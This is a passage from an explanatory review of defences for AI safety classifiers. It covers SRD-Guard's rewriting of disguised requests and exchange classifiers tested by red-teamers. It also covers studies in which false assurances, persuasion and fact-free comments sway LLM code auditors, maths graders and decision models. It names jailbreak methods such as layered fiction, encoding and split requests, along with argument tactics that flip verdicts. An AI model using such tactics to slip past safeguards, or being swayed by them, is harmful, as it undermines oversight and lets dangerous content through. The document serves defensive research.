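2. Four small language models from different developers each rate the original and the five rewrites from 0 (no risk) to 10, which makes 24 ratings.
3. The software averages the four ratings of each text. Call the original's average S₀ and the rewrites' averages S₁ to S₅.
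4. It then averages S₁ to S₅ and subtracts S₀. A positive difference means that the request looks riskier when stated plainly.
5. If any of the six scores is 6 or more, the system blocks the message. If all six are below 3, it passes the message on unchanged. In the remaining grey zone, a positive difference means that the chatbot receives the highest-scoring rewrite with a safety warning. Otherwise, it receives the original with a warning.

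Three invented requests show how the rules work. The first is the locksmith story. In the second, a novelist wants a scene in which a thief loses their nerve outside a storage unit. In the third, someone writing a leaflet for tenants asks why cheap padlocks fail.

| Request | Original | Five rewrites | Mean of rewrites | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locksmith story | 2.5 | 6.5, 5.75, 6.25, 5.5, 6.0 | 6.0 | +3.5 | Block |
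| Novelist's scene | 2.25 | 2.0, 1.75, 2.5, 1.5, 2.25 | 2.0 | −0.25 | Pass unchanged |
| Padlock leaflet | 3.5 | 4.25, 5.0, 3.75, 4.5, 5.5 | 4.6 | +1.1 | Send the 5.5 version with a warning |

The locksmith story would have passed on its original score of 2.5. The novelist's message scores about the same but contains no other request, so stating it plainly changes little. The leaflet writer's result is more awkward because the chatbot never sees their message, only the version that sounded most dangerous, which may not mention the leaflet. Wang and colleagues chose the riskiest version because they found a chatbot is more likely to recognise and refuse a harmful request in that form.

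The leaflet request is also close to a block. Its highest score, 5.5, is the average of four models' ratings. If two of the models had each rated that rewrite one point higher, the average would have been 6 and the system would have blocked the message. The difference between the rewrites and the original only determines which version of a grey-zone message the chatbot receives, and has no influence on blocking.

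### How well SRD-Guard worked

Wang and colleagues took 300 harmful requests and disguised each one with three published attack methods. DeepInception uses layered fiction, CIPHER uses encoding, and UniAttack, which the same team had developed earlier, uses misleading context. To measure over-refusal, they used 300 harmless requests that sound risky. They protected two chatbots: Llama-3-8B-Uncensored, which has little safety training, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which refuses many harmful requests by itself.

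They then removed one part of the system at a time. In the table below, defence success is the share of disguised requests that did not lead to harmful output, averaged across the three attacks. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the system refused.

| Version | Llama: defence success | Llama: over-refusal | DeepSeek: defence success | DeepSeek: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
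| Full system | 91.4% | 8.0% | 100% | 12.0% |
| No rewriting | 50.7% | 8.5% | 64.5% | 16.5% |
| One scoring model instead of four | 90.3% | 37.0% | 96.3% | 50.0% |
| No decision rules | 79.3% | 24.5% | 79.5% | 32.5% |

Defence success includes the chatbot's own refusals, so it can't be calculated by subtracting a classifier's attack success rate from 100%. With no defence, DeepSeek already avoided harmful output on about 48% to 85% of the disguised requests, depending on the attack. SRD-Guard recognised about 93% of the attacks but deliberately left some in the grey zone for the chatbot to refuse, so defence success could reach 100% without SRD-Guard blocking everything. Over-refusal rose by only 2.3 points on Llama and 2 points on DeepSeek compared with no defence.

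The results without rewriting are the best evidence for this view. The scoring models stayed the same, but defence success fell by 41 points on Llama and 35 on DeepSeek. On Llama, success fell from 98% to 47% against layered fiction and from 85% to 63% against encoding. On DeepSeek, success against encoding fell from 100% to 54%, while success against fiction was 91% without rewriting. Removing the rewrites did not reduce over-refusal on either chatbot, so they did more than make the system stricter.

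Looking for the sender's aim is not enough by itself. A rival defence called Intention Analysis has the chatbot identify the aim of a message before answering. With this defence, Llama refused 46% of the harmless requests in the same tests, and DeepSeek refused 38%.

Using several scoring models mainly reduced false alarms. The single model in the third row was Llama 3 8B, which tends to give high risk ratings, and averaging it with three others reduced the effect of that tendency. But adding models didn't always help. On encoded requests to the Llama chatbot, four scoring models gave 85% defence success and 8% over-refusal, while adding a fifth worsened these figures to 66% and 32%. Averaging works best when the models use the scale in roughly the same way, which a developer can't assume.

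Four models and five rewrites gave the best results in this comparison, and the main results use the same setting. If Wang and colleagues chose that setting because of these tests, the main figures probably make the method look somewhat better than it is.

### How rewriting can fail

The rewriter is also a language model, and it processes the attacker's message. If the message makes a harmful aim seem innocent, all five rewrites may describe it as innocent, and the scoring models will have nothing alarming to rate. Because one model writes all five, the rewrites are much less independent than they look. In the DeepSeek tests, the rewriter was a version of the same model as the chatbot it protected, so an argument that worked on one could well have worked on the other.

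A rewriter might also refuse to restate a harmful request, as the translator did in the test by Li and colleagues. The refusal message would probably get a low score because it contains no harmful request, so it would be sensible to treat a refusal as grounds for review. Wang and colleagues do not report how often their rewriter refused.

The SRD-Guard tests used three fixed attack methods rather than an adaptive attacker, and Wang and colleagues assumed the attacker had no access to the safety mechanisms. Their results apply to a sender who doesn't know that a rewriter will read the message first.

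Rewriting can also remove important context. A tenant who has lost the key to their own storage unit and a thief may both want to open a padlock, and their requests look the same if the rewrite omits who owns the unit. The small rise in over-refusal suggests that losing context doesn't often lead to a refusal, since many of the harmless test requests combined a sensitive subject with a legitimate purpose. But the over-refusal rate doesn't include people like the leaflet writer, who may get an answer to a blunter question than the one they asked. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't achieve both perfect defence and zero over-refusal.

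Then there is the effect of taking several readings and blocking on the highest. Suppose each reading wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages, and errors on one reading are independent of errors on the others. The probability that at least one of six readings raises a false alarm is

1 − 0.98⁶ ≈ 0.114

or about 11%. A service with 1,000 harmless messages would wrongly flag about 114 of them instead of 20. Six versions of the same message are not independent, so the real figure should be somewhere between 2% and 11%, depending on how much the errors overlap.

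GLiGuard shows a drawback of this kind. Zaratiana and colleagues flagged a prompt if any of the model's safety verdict, harm category or jailbreak label indicated a problem. This caught more harm on two sets of mostly clear-cut harmful prompts. But on OpenAI's moderation set, which has more borderline cases, extra false alarms lowered the F1 score (which penalises both misses and false alarms) from 73.0 to 66.9.

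In SRD-Guard's tests with encoded requests, over-refusal was 24% with one rewrite, 8% with five and 12% with seven. Adding a rewrite to an existing set gives the request another chance to reach the blocking score, so the rule should not produce a fall from 24% to 8%. Wang and colleagues describe five as a good balance between variety and stability, but that doesn't explain the fall. The rewriter may write differently when it has to produce several versions, or the results may be noisy.

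### Scoring the answer together with the request

Another way to recover a hidden request is to wait for the chatbot to decode it and then check the answer, but the answer can be disguised too. For example, someone might ask a chatbot to reveal the ending of a film but to name every character after a vegetable. A spoiler filter that checks only the answer will find a carrot betraying a turnip. If it also has the request, it can identify who betrayed whom.

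Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic found this kind of weakness in their earlier defence, which used one classifier for the request and another for the answer alone. Some attackers split a harmful request into pieces and scattered them through a long harmless text. Others asked for the answer in substitute words that made sense only when read with the request.

They replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which first assesses the request and then rescores the answer every few words, taking the request into account. A request split into scattered pieces often becomes recognisable at this stage because the chatbot has to put the pieces back together to answer.

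Human testers then tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five of the eight answered with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Testers found 13 of these in 695,000 queries to the old system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one, about half the rate.

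At the old rate, testers would have found about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, so finding only two could easily be luck. A later version gives better support. Testers found five vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, compared with about 11 expected at the old rate, although that version also used newer models and different test questions.

The first exchange classifier needed about 50% more compute to run than the old pair. The later version reduced this by checking every exchange with a classifier that needs little compute and passing about 10% of them to a stronger one. A final version, which also used readings of the chatbot's internal activity, flagged only 0.05% of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no tester found an attack that got all eight questions answered in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

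Reading the whole exchange has an advantage over rewriting, because the classifier can assess the chatbot's answer instead of predicting it. When a message hides a harmful request in a harmless-looking question, the answer shows which one the chatbot responded to. This doesn't help a phishing filter, because an email has no answer to check. The tests also covered a narrow subject where what counts as harm is fairly clear, so they provide little evidence of how well the approach would work for vaguer risks.

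### Training a classifier to name the goal and the framing

Instead of rewriting the request, a developer can train a classifier to identify both what the sender wants and how they present it. GLiGuard's jailbreak labels are a version of this, since they include role-play, hypothetical scenarios and obfuscated text.

The strategy labels added little to GLiGuard's safety verdicts. Using them as an extra reason to flag a prompt raised the average F1 score only from 87.0 to 87.2, and Zaratiana and colleagues left them out of the default rule. The training data may partly explain the small gain. The researchers had GPT-4.1 label the strategies in harmful prompts but automatically labelled every safe prompt "benign". The training data therefore contained no harmless prompts labelled as role-play, and GLiGuard may have learned to treat role-play as just another sign of harm.

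SecWest's *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal* announces a talk by Rajesh Khanna Bolloju on a classifier that predicts whether a prompt is harmful, what its goal is and which framing disguises that goal. The developers generated artificial attacks by combining goals and framings, and use automated agents to keep looking for new attacks that get past the classifier. They release a retrained model only if it still catches enough attacks and keeps false alarms within a set limit. The announcement gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

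Farzam and colleagues added a small module to a language model and trained it to separate a prompt's goal from its framing. They trained it on the model's internal activity for pairs of prompts that share a goal but have different framings, and pairs that share a framing but have different goals. The module produces one representation of the goal and another of the framing, and a detector then flags unusual framings. They report better detection of disguised requests across several families of models. The method needs access to a model's internal activity, so a customer can't apply it to a hosted classifier such as Jev.

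A novelist and an attacker may use the same framing, so an alarm based on framing alone could flag both. Farzam and colleagues deliberately avoid separating a request's goal from its framing completely. In a coherent request, the framing has to make sense for the goal. A retired locksmith is a natural character to explain a padlock but an odd one to explain a tax return. The framing therefore always contains some information about the goal, and they warn that forcing the two apart could remove signals that a safety check needs.

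## The view that classifiers trust claims of safety without checking them

A classifier can find the harmful part of a text and still rate the risk too low because the text also says that someone has already dealt with the danger. On this view, the main weakness is that language models check claims of danger but accept claims of safety without checking them, even when the same evidence would disprove either one.

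People do something similar. A homeowner who hears that gas is leaking behind the boiler goes to look, but one who hears that an engineer serviced the boiler in March usually doesn't, although that claim could be just as false. Reassurance takes away the reason to look, whereas a warning gives people a place to start. This helps attackers who want a low score, because they would offer reassurance anyway. The remedy is to check each reassuring claim in a separate step and let it affect the score only if the evidence confirms it.

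The view also makes a testable prediction. A false reassurance should change a classifier's verdict more than an equally false alarm does.

### The same code with true and false notes

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested this prediction on language models that audit code for security flaws. They used a public dataset that pairs flawed functions (short units of a program) with developers' later repairs of them. An ideal auditor flags the flawed function and clears the repaired one. Eleven model configurations from four vendors ran 16,572 audits on 916 pairs.

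Liu and Gao also wrote an analysis program that produces notes about each function's risky operations, such as fetching an item from a list by its position. A note can report a check that protects the operation, for example one that rejects negative positions. It can also report a concern, for example that nothing stops the position from running past the end of the list. The models audited functions under six conditions that differed only in the notes:

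- no notes
- all the true notes
- only the true notes about operations that the repair affected
- only true notes about other operations
- false assurances, which replaced the relevant concerns about a flawed function with invented guarantees that the missing check was there
- false alarms, which reported that a check in a repaired function was missing or gave no protection

A model could disprove the false notes by reading the function. In one case, the line that supposedly contained the check only returned an error code.

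Liu and Gao measured the effect of false notes by comparing them with true notes about the same operations. Any note, even an accurate one, gives the model more to read and directs it to a particular operation, which could change the verdict. Comparing false notes with no notes would have mixed these effects with the effect of the note being false. True and false notes share these effects, so any difference in the verdicts should come from whether the notes are true.

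The results for the first four configurations were:

| Model | Flawed functions found, true notes | Flawed functions found, false assurances | Repaired functions cleared, true notes | Repaired functions cleared, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% | 64% | 67% | 79% |
| deepseek-flash with reasoning | 87% | 90% | 37% | 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro with reasoning | 97% | 83% | 29% | 32% |
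| qwen-plus | 88% | 87% | 31% | 39% |

When given false assurances, deepseek-chat missed ten flawed functions that it had found with true notes, and found only one that it had missed with true notes. Deepseek-v4-pro also found fewer flaws, but that result is based on 29 functions and could be chance. Liu and Gao later added seven models, four of which found significantly fewer flaws, with drops of 13 to 19 points.

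False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations, and they raised it in two. When a note falsely reported a missing check, the model typically went to the line in question, found the check and cleared the function. Showing all the true notes raised accuracy by only 2 points in the two configurations that Liu and Gao tested this way.

However, the false notes on a flawed function both add a guarantee and remove the correct warning found in the true notes. True notes about the relevant operations had raised deepseek-chat's detection by about 6 points over no notes, so losing the warning may explain part of the 11-point drop. The prompt also described the analysis as exact for the function's own code, which gave the models some reason to rely on it. But that can't explain why they relied on assurances more than warnings, because the same description covered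 both.

### Allowing for models that flag almost everything

Accuracy is a poor measure of trust when a model flags nearly every function. A false alarm can't push such a model much further, and a false assurance may not be enough to stop it flagging. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts in its own direction:

assurance shift = share of flawed functions cleared with false assurances − share cleared with true notes

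alarm shift = share of repaired functions flagged with false alarms − share flagged with true notes

asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

Suppose a model clears 20% of flawed functions when their notes are true and 35% when the notes are false assurances. Its assurance shift is 0.15. If it also flags 40% of repaired functions when their notes are true and 35% when the notes are false alarms, its alarm shift is −0.05. The asymmetry is the first shift minus the second, or 0.20. A model that followed both kinds of false note equally would have an asymmetry of zero.

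Liu and Gao devised this measure after they had seen the first four configurations, which had a mean asymmetry of 0.13. Because a measure chosen after seeing the data can reflect a chance pattern, they wrote down the hypothesis and fixed the analysis before running seven more models. Those seven had a mean asymmetry of 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.24. False assurances moved verdicts towards "safe" by 0.11 on average, while false alarms moved them away from "vulnerable" by 0.06.

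The asymmetry was positive for six of the seven models. The exception, Kimi K2.6, flagged most functions whatever the notes contained. No outside body recorded the date of the plan, so readers can't verify the researchers' claim that it came first. Even so, a result this consistent across vendors is good evidence.

### Whether the models could have caught the false assurances

The auditors' written answers fit the same explanation. Two language models labelled a sample of answers from DeepSeek models for explicit rejections of the false note. From those labels, Liu and Gao estimate that the DeepSeek models rejected false assurances in 43% to 50% of answers and false alarms in 70% to 81%. The auditors often repeated an assurance as fact and moved on to another operation. The model qwen-plus, however, disputed false assurances slightly more often than false alarms, and in the main set of functions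 false assurances barely affected its accuracy.

Another possible explanation is that assurances are harder to disprove. A model can disprove an alarm by finding one check, but to disprove an assurance it has to establish that no adequate check exists. Liu and Gao tested this by asking deepseek-chat directly whether each claim was true. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could usually recognize either kind when asked.

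Difficulty seems to matter somewhat. In 57 pairs that had both kinds of false note, deepseek-chat refuted every false alarm in 48 of the repaired functions, but every false assurance in only 36 of the flawed ones. Missing a single false assurance may be enough to pass a dangerous function. The test used only one model, so it can't show how much of the asymmetry in other models comes from difficulty.

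### Checking each claim in a separate step

The defence that Liu and Gao eventually chose separates checking a claim from deciding whether the code is safe:

1. A first call gives the model the function and a numbered list of the analysis program's claims. It does not ask whether the function is vulnerable.
2. The model compares each claim with the code, quotes the line that decides it, and marks the claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear.
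3. The software keeps the confirmed claims and labels the unclear ones as unconfirmed. It moves the refuted ones to a separate list of claims that the code contradicts.
4. A second call gives the auditor the function and both lists, and asks for a verdict.

They fixed this method in advance and ran it once on 300 new pairs. With false assurances, deepseek-chat's detection rose from 54% to 66%. With the defence, it found 23 flawed functions that it had missed before and missed 6 that it had found before. With true notes, its accuracy stayed the same. For qwen-plus, detection rose from 78% to 84% with false assurances and fell by 5 points with true notes, but both changes could be due to chance.

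Deepseek-chat gained 12 points from the defence, although false assurances had lowered its detection on these pairs by only 6 points compared with true notes. The defence probably does more than cancel a false claim, because a guarantee that the code contradicts is a strong hint that the function has a flaw. This would explain why, in earlier tests, showing the refuted claims gained 13 points while silently removing them gained only 6. But the false assurances appeared only on flawed functions, so the study doesn't show whether the same hint would cause false alarms when a tool makes a wrong claim about sound code.

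The checking step is also biased. When Liu and Gao had deepseek-chat check true notes, it refuted only 2% of the assurances but 45% of the concerns. A developer who is mainly worried about manipulation might therefore check only the assurances, though Liu and Gao didn't test that version.

Simpler defences did worse. The best of the first four relabelled each assurance as something the auditor still had to verify, without adding a separate check. It raised deepseek-chat's detection from 64% to 82% on the functions Liu and Gao used to compare the four, but only from 38% to 45% on functions from 192 new pairs, which could be chance. Trying several prompts and keeping the best tends to select one that did well on those examples partly by chance. Printing the cited line of code beside each claim didn't help, even when the line plainly contradicted the claim.

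### Persuading judges of mathematics answers

Grading mathematics is another way to test whether models rely on claims they could check. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 14 LLM judges deliberately flawed solutions to problems from six mathematics benchmarks. The judges scored each solution from 0 to 5, with and without added persuasion.

The researchers tried seven techniques. In three, they claimed that the judge had approved similar reasoning before, that most people agreed with the solution, or that an expert had validated it. In the other four, they flattered the judge, asked for pity, stressed the effort behind the answer, or appealed to the judge's role as a logical evaluator.

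In the detailed results for four judges, each technique was tried on 24 combinations of judge and benchmark. Stressing effort raised marks in 23 of them, claiming consistency with past judgments in 22, claiming expert validation in 18, claiming majority support in 11, and appealing to pity in 7. Claimed consistency had the largest effect, an average increase of 3.55% in the cases where it worked, or about 0.12 points on a typical mark of 3.5.

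These averages leave out the cases where persuasion failed or backfired. GPT-4o gave the persuasive version lower marks in 28 of 42 comparisons, and a claim of majority support lowered its marks on all six benchmarks. But two techniques could have a much larger effect than one. Together, claiming consistency and appealing to the judge's role raised one mid-sized model's marks by 6% to 11%. When Hwang and colleagues told that model to ignore persuasion, only some of the effects shrank. Asking it to explain its reasoning first tended to make the effects larger.

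A model that rates risk, like a judge that marks solutions, can have all the evidence it needs and still give a more favorable score because of a sentence that adds no evidence. The size of the effect is harder to apply to risk scores, because a rise from 3.5 to 3.6 changes a decision only if the threshold lies between them, and marks for a flawed solution can include credit for the parts that are right.

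The study also only partly supports the trust explanation. The technique that worked most often, stressing effort, makes no claim about whether the answer is correct, so checking claims would not remove its effect. The researchers did not test false criticism of correct answers, so they could not look for an asymmetry.

### Clear flaws and borderline cases

*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) provides the best evidence against this view. Thornton wrote 100 short pieces of code with one known flaw each and added comments falsely claiming that a security team had reviewed the code or that another system handled the danger. Without these comments, five commercial models, including the leading ones of early 2026, found 89% to 96% of the flaws, and three open models found 53% to 72%. The false comments raised or lowered detection rates by at most about 5 percentage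 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. More elaborate deceptions were no more effective.

This is a serious problem for a broad version of the view. If models accepted reassurance, the open models should have missed many more flaws, because their detection rates had plenty of room to fall. However, each model reviewed each version only once, so the study could have missed an effect of a few points. The scoring counted a flaw as found if the answer contained a relevant keyword, which a model might have copied from the comment. A small audit found this in only 1 of 14 answers. Thornton also used fixed comments and did not measure false alarms.

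The flaws were also easier to find than those in Liu and Gao's study. Thornton confirmed that ordinary analysis tools could detect all of them. In Liu and Gao's main set, deepseek-chat found only 45% of the flawed functions when it had no notes. A reassurance may have little influence when the flaw is obvious and more when the model is already unsure. The supposed source may matter too, since a programmer's comment has less authority than notes from a tool described in the prompt as exact.

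False reassurance has misled models in other settings. In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) found that misleading descriptions of code changes can lead automated reviewers to accept known security flaws. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) reports that an unsupported claim of authorisation made all nine models tested more likely to approve harmful material. Li and colleagues found that forged verdicts had a similar effect on the phishing classifiers they tested.

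A study of medical triage gives some support to the idea that borderline cases are more vulnerable. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 written patient cases. The tool rated the urgency of each case on four levels, from monitoring at home to going to an emergency department. In cases where doctors considered two levels reasonable, adding a friend or relative who played down the symptoms raised the share of changed ratings from 3.3% to 13.3%. The addition had no significant effect in cases with one correct level.

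But only 21 of the 40 changed ratings moved towards less urgent care. The reassurance seems to have destabilised borderline ratings more than it lowered them, so the fourfold increase is weaker evidence for the view than it first appears.

Some models also trust claims of danger without checking them. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) told eight models that an earlier automated analysis had marked a piece of code as safe or as vulnerable. Six generally moved towards the stated verdict. In five of those six, a "safe" verdict shifted detection by an average of 11 points and a "vulnerable" verdict by 8. When the researchers mentioned only whether the code had passed earlier security checks, a pass shifted detection by 4 points, while a failure still shifted it by 8.

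Claims about the code also had the opposite of their intended effect. GPT-5.2's detection rate fell by about 9 points when it read that the code was vulnerable, while reading that the code was safe had almost no effect. When models did change their verdict to "vulnerable", they often described a flaw that wasn't there.

These results are compatible with Liu and Gao's because the alarms were different. The model can look for a particular check that is said to be missing, but it has no easy way to refute a bare verdict that the code is vulnerable. The asymmetry may therefore apply mainly to claims specific enough to check.

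### Claims that nothing can confirm

Verifying a claim separately requires something to compare it with. Liu and Gao had the code, and some business decisions have a record that serves the same purpose. In *The Follow-Up Effect*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested models that approve or deny requests such as refunds and insurance claims. Each model received written criteria, a sheet of verified facts, and a customer's note that the prompt labelled as unverified. In 130 requests, the sheet showed that one required item was missing, so the correct decision was to deny the request.

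An invented fact that filled the gap raised wrong approvals by 5.7 to 22.1 points in the four model families when they answered without extended reasoning. Arguments, emotional appeals and insults that added no facts raised wrong approvals by at most 3.1 points. This fits the view well, since the models mostly resisted pressure but sometimes accepted a false statement. But Jev was much less resistant to flawed arguments in *JevAdvBench*.

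The timing of a claim also mattered. Yao and colleagues compared an invented fact inside the original request with the same fact in a separate message, sent after the reviewer had replied only "Noted." The separate message won more approvals in six of seven model settings, and a repeat test confirmed the gap in four. In one example, a customer wrote that a receipt was attached when it wasn't. Claude Haiku 5.5 approved the request when the customer wrote this in reply to its denial, but denied it when the same words came with a fresh request. Ordinary software could have caught the lie by checking for an attachment.

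A reminder of the evidence helped. After a line stating that the company had rechecked its records and found no change, only one setting still had a significant gap between the separate message and the original request. Telling the models to treat everything from the customer as unverified worked better than the prompt-only defences in Liu and Gao's study. When customers replied to a denial with an invented fact, this instruction held approvals to 5.2% or less in three of the four families. But it also made Haiku approve fewer requests when the fact sheet did confirm the missing item. GPT-6.1-Sol, a newer model, approved none of the 130 requests under any condition tested, though the researchers had also used its judgments to select the cases.

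Many statements that matter to a risk score can't be checked against a record. A company can look in its own logs to see whether a moderator approved a post. But if someone asking how to open a padlock says the question is for a novel, there may be nothing to check. A real novelist may have no proof, and a published book wouldn't show why its author wants to open this padlock.

Systems that check claims one at a time can at least avoid treating an unsupported claim as a fact. *VERDI* (2026) describes judges that compare each claim with source evidence and can label it "not found" as well as "verified" or "fabricated". In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), language models turn each claim into a set of required checks, carry them out and audit the results, but only ordinary software can issue a passing verdict.

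Neither can determine how much an unconfirmed purpose should count. If the classifier ignores a user's claim to be writing a novel, it gives the same score to a novelist and a thief who send the same request. If it lowers the score because of that claim, the thief can get the lower score by making the same claim. Verification also has nothing to check in a comment that doesn't change the facts.

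## The view that text from outsiders should have no influence on the score

Even when nobody disputes the facts, an outsider's argument about them has to be judged, and it may persuade a language model that judges it. A second model that checks for manipulation has the same weakness, because it also has to read the text. A defence should therefore depend on who wrote the text, not on what it says. Text from a writer with no authority over the facts of the case should not change the score, however sensible it sounds.

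Courts apply this idea to jurors. A judge tells them not to read newspaper coverage of the trial, rather than letting them read it and asking them to discount the unfair parts.

One reason to take this view seriously is that Hwang and colleagues found that language models marking mathematics solutions gave flawed ones higher marks after a little persuasion. Larger models were not much more resistant, and persuasion still worked when a model compared two solutions instead of marking one.

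Wang and colleagues, a different team from the developers of SRD-Guard, make the fullest argument for this view in their November 2026 study of fact-invariant comments. They base a defence called the Provenance Gate on one principle from rational choice theory and another from game theory.

### When a changed decision counts as manipulation

The first principle is invariance. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described it as the requirement that different descriptions of the same choice lead to the same preference. They considered it the only main assumption behind the standard theory of rational choice that every theorist accepted.

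People violate it anyway. In one of their examples, respondents chose between two treatments for lung cancer. One group read that 90 of 100 surgery patients live through the operation and its aftermath, and 34 are alive after five years. With radiation, all 100 live through the treatment and 22 are alive after five years. A second group read the same figures expressed as deaths. In the first group, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% in the second, and the effect was no smaller among experienced physicians.

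Tversky and Kahneman point out that invariance would hold if people converted every description to a standard form before choosing. Vision works roughly like this, since a white circle still looks round and white when seen from an angle in dim light. SRD-Guard tries to produce a standard form by rewriting a request in plain words, while the Provenance Gate does so by leaving text out.

Wang and colleagues treat the correct decision as a rule applied to facts:

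correct decision = R(F)

The rule, *R*, consists of the question's possible answers and its criterion, and *F* is the facts of the case. Some sources, such as the case record or a designated reviewer, have authority to supply or change those facts, while others, such as an anonymous commenter, do not. A change in the decision is legitimate only if it results from an authorized source changing the facts. Any other change in the decision is a manipulation.

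Suppose a model decides a case correctly, and an outsider then adds a comment that states no new fact. Neither *F* nor *R* has changed, so R(F) is the same. If the model now gives a different answer, that answer must be wrong. Wang and colleagues used this reasoning to count errors without judging each new answer on its merits.

The reasoning doesn't work if the model's first answer was wrong, because the comment may have corrected it. But the definition counts even a helpful correction as manipulation when it comes from an outsider. That is an odd use of the word, and it means the definition protects the authority of certain sources, which is not quite the same as protecting the truth.

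### Why an unverifiable message may deserve no weight

The second principle comes from research on cheap talk, economists' term for messages that are free to send and that the receiver can't verify. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, introduced the standard model, in which a better-informed sender sends a message to a receiver whose action affects them both. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this model with models of verifiable disclosure, where a sender can withhold information but can't lie.

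An invented example shows why trust in such messages can collapse. Out of 100 messages to a chatbot, 20 are harmful. At first, 48 of the 80 harmless senders and 2 of the 20 harmful ones write that their purpose is educational. Only 2 of those 50 messages, or 4%, are harmful, so it seems reasonable for a classifier to lower their scores. The harmful senders notice, and all 20 start claiming an educational purpose. Now 20 of the 68 messages with that claim are harmful, or 29%, which is higher than the 20% rate among all messages. The claim has become a sign of harm, so senders have a reason to drop it again. Their behavior settles only when the claim is equally common in harmful and harmless messages, and it then gives the classifier no information.

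Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of a game theory course at MIT, shows that no message is informative in equilibrium if the two sides' interests are directly opposed, or if the receiver has two possible actions and the sender always wants the same one. The second condition describes an attacker well, because someone trying to get past a filter wants the text to pass whether it is harmful or not.

This argument applies less well to other outsiders. Wolitzky also shows that cheap talk can be useful when interests are partly shared. In one example, a seller has two products and just wants to sell one of them. Saying which is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and the buyer gains too. Similarly, a customer who wants a support ticket to reach the right team has little reason to mislead the software that routes it, so ignoring what the customer writes discards useful information.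 Giving text zero weight is the right policy for a known adversary, but applying it as a precaution to a stranger who may or may not be one risks the same loss.

The theory also assumes that the receiver draws every conclusion the available facts support. Real models overlook things, so a comment with no new facts can still help by pointing to a line in the record that the model missed.

### How often fact-invariant comments changed decisions

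Wang and colleagues tested typed decision models on 300 questions from public test sets: 100 yes-or-no questions about short passages, 100 multiple-choice questions about long stories such as murder mysteries, and 100 that asked for a rating of a film review. The results measure how easily these models can be argued out of a correct answer, but none of the questions was a risk case, so the rate for risk scores could be higher or lower.

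The researchers had a language model write up to ten comments per question, each at most 400 characters long, and labeled them all as external. A second language model, which was not given the correct answer, discarded any comment that added a fact, contradicted the record, altered the question, told the model what to answer or claimed authority. The attacker could try many comments on a question and see the probability each one produced, so the results are closer to a worst case than to the effect of a typical remark.

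A decision counted as changed only if the answer crossed the boundary by at least a tenth of the scale. Jev's results were:

| Type of question | Correct before the comments | Changed by the comments | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short passages | 91 | 20 | 22% |
| Long stories | 67 | 44 | 66% |
| Film reviews | 58 | 11 | 19% |
| All | 216 | 75 | 35% |

Asking the same question again without comments changed only 1.4% of the answers. When Wang and colleagues repeated each of the 75 successful attacks five times, 72 produced the wrong answer every time.

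Their method depends on the comments containing no new facts, so they had another model recheck the added text, and it cleared 65 of the 75 attacks. Two people also read a random sample of 30. At least one of them objected to three, but they did not agree on a violation in any. A fairly small model wrote the comments. On a subset of 59 questions, using a stronger model to write them raised the share of attacks that both succeeded and passed the recheck from 34% to 58%.

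The other five models were easier to sway than Jev. They were Laya, three sizes of an open model called Kev, and Strands, an open model associated with Amazon Web Services. Each comparison uses only questions that both Jev and the other model had answered correctly.

| Model | Decisions changed | Jev on the same questions |
|---|---|---|
| Laya | 54% | 15% |
| Kev, 0.8 billion parameters | 62% | 31% |
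| Kev, 4 billion | 48% | 29% |
| Kev, 9 billion | 47% | 28% |
| Strands | 67% | 30% |

Laya can't read texts as long as the stories, so its figures cover only the passages and reviews. The story questions were the most vulnerable for Strands and the two larger versions of Kev, as they were for Jev.

Wang and colleagues suggest that comments work best where a question leaves the most unstated, as a judgment about a long story does. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the pattern, because Jev was less accurate on film reviews than on stories before any attack. However, requiring a clear margin hides some of the movement on reviews, where comments pushed 43% of the correct ratings across a boundary, mostly by a small amount.

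### Four ways to argue without adding a fact

The comments used four kinds of argument. Suppose a library fines anyone who returns a book after Friday, and its records show that a borrower put one in the returns box on Saturday morning, before the library opened. Someone arguing against the fine could:

- **reinterpret a fact**, by stressing that the book was there before opening time and so was hardly late
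- **add a step of reasoning**, by proposing that anything returned before opening belongs with the previous day's books
- **reinterpret the criterion**, by claiming that "after Friday" should mean too late for the next reader
- **support another answer**, by arguing that "no fine" suits this return better than "fine" does

None of these changes the date the book was returned. In the tests, comments that reinterpreted the criterion moved the model's score, on average, two to four times as far as any other kind, and they made up 62% of the comments that succeeded alone.

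This result also supports the view that unclear questions are to blame, since a precise criterion is harder to reinterpret. Wang and colleagues recommend explicit thresholds and definitions. But when they left out arguments about the criterion, the attack still changed 15 of 58 decisions, compared with 20 when all four kinds of argument were available, and that difference could be due to chance. A precise criterion would probably weaken the strongest kind of argument, but an attacker could still use the other three.

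### How the Provenance Gate works

The gate relies on the application knowing who wrote each entry in a case. It has six steps:

1. The application gets a decision on the original record alone.
2. When new entries arrive, it gets a decision on the record with all of them.
3. It removes every entry from an unauthorized source and gets a decision on what remains. This is the trusted decision. If no authorized entries have arrived, the input is the same as in the first step, and the application can reuse that answer.
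4. In the same query, it asks the model whether any remaining entry changes or reinterprets the rule, as opposed to updating the facts. Wang and colleagues call this question the rule probe.
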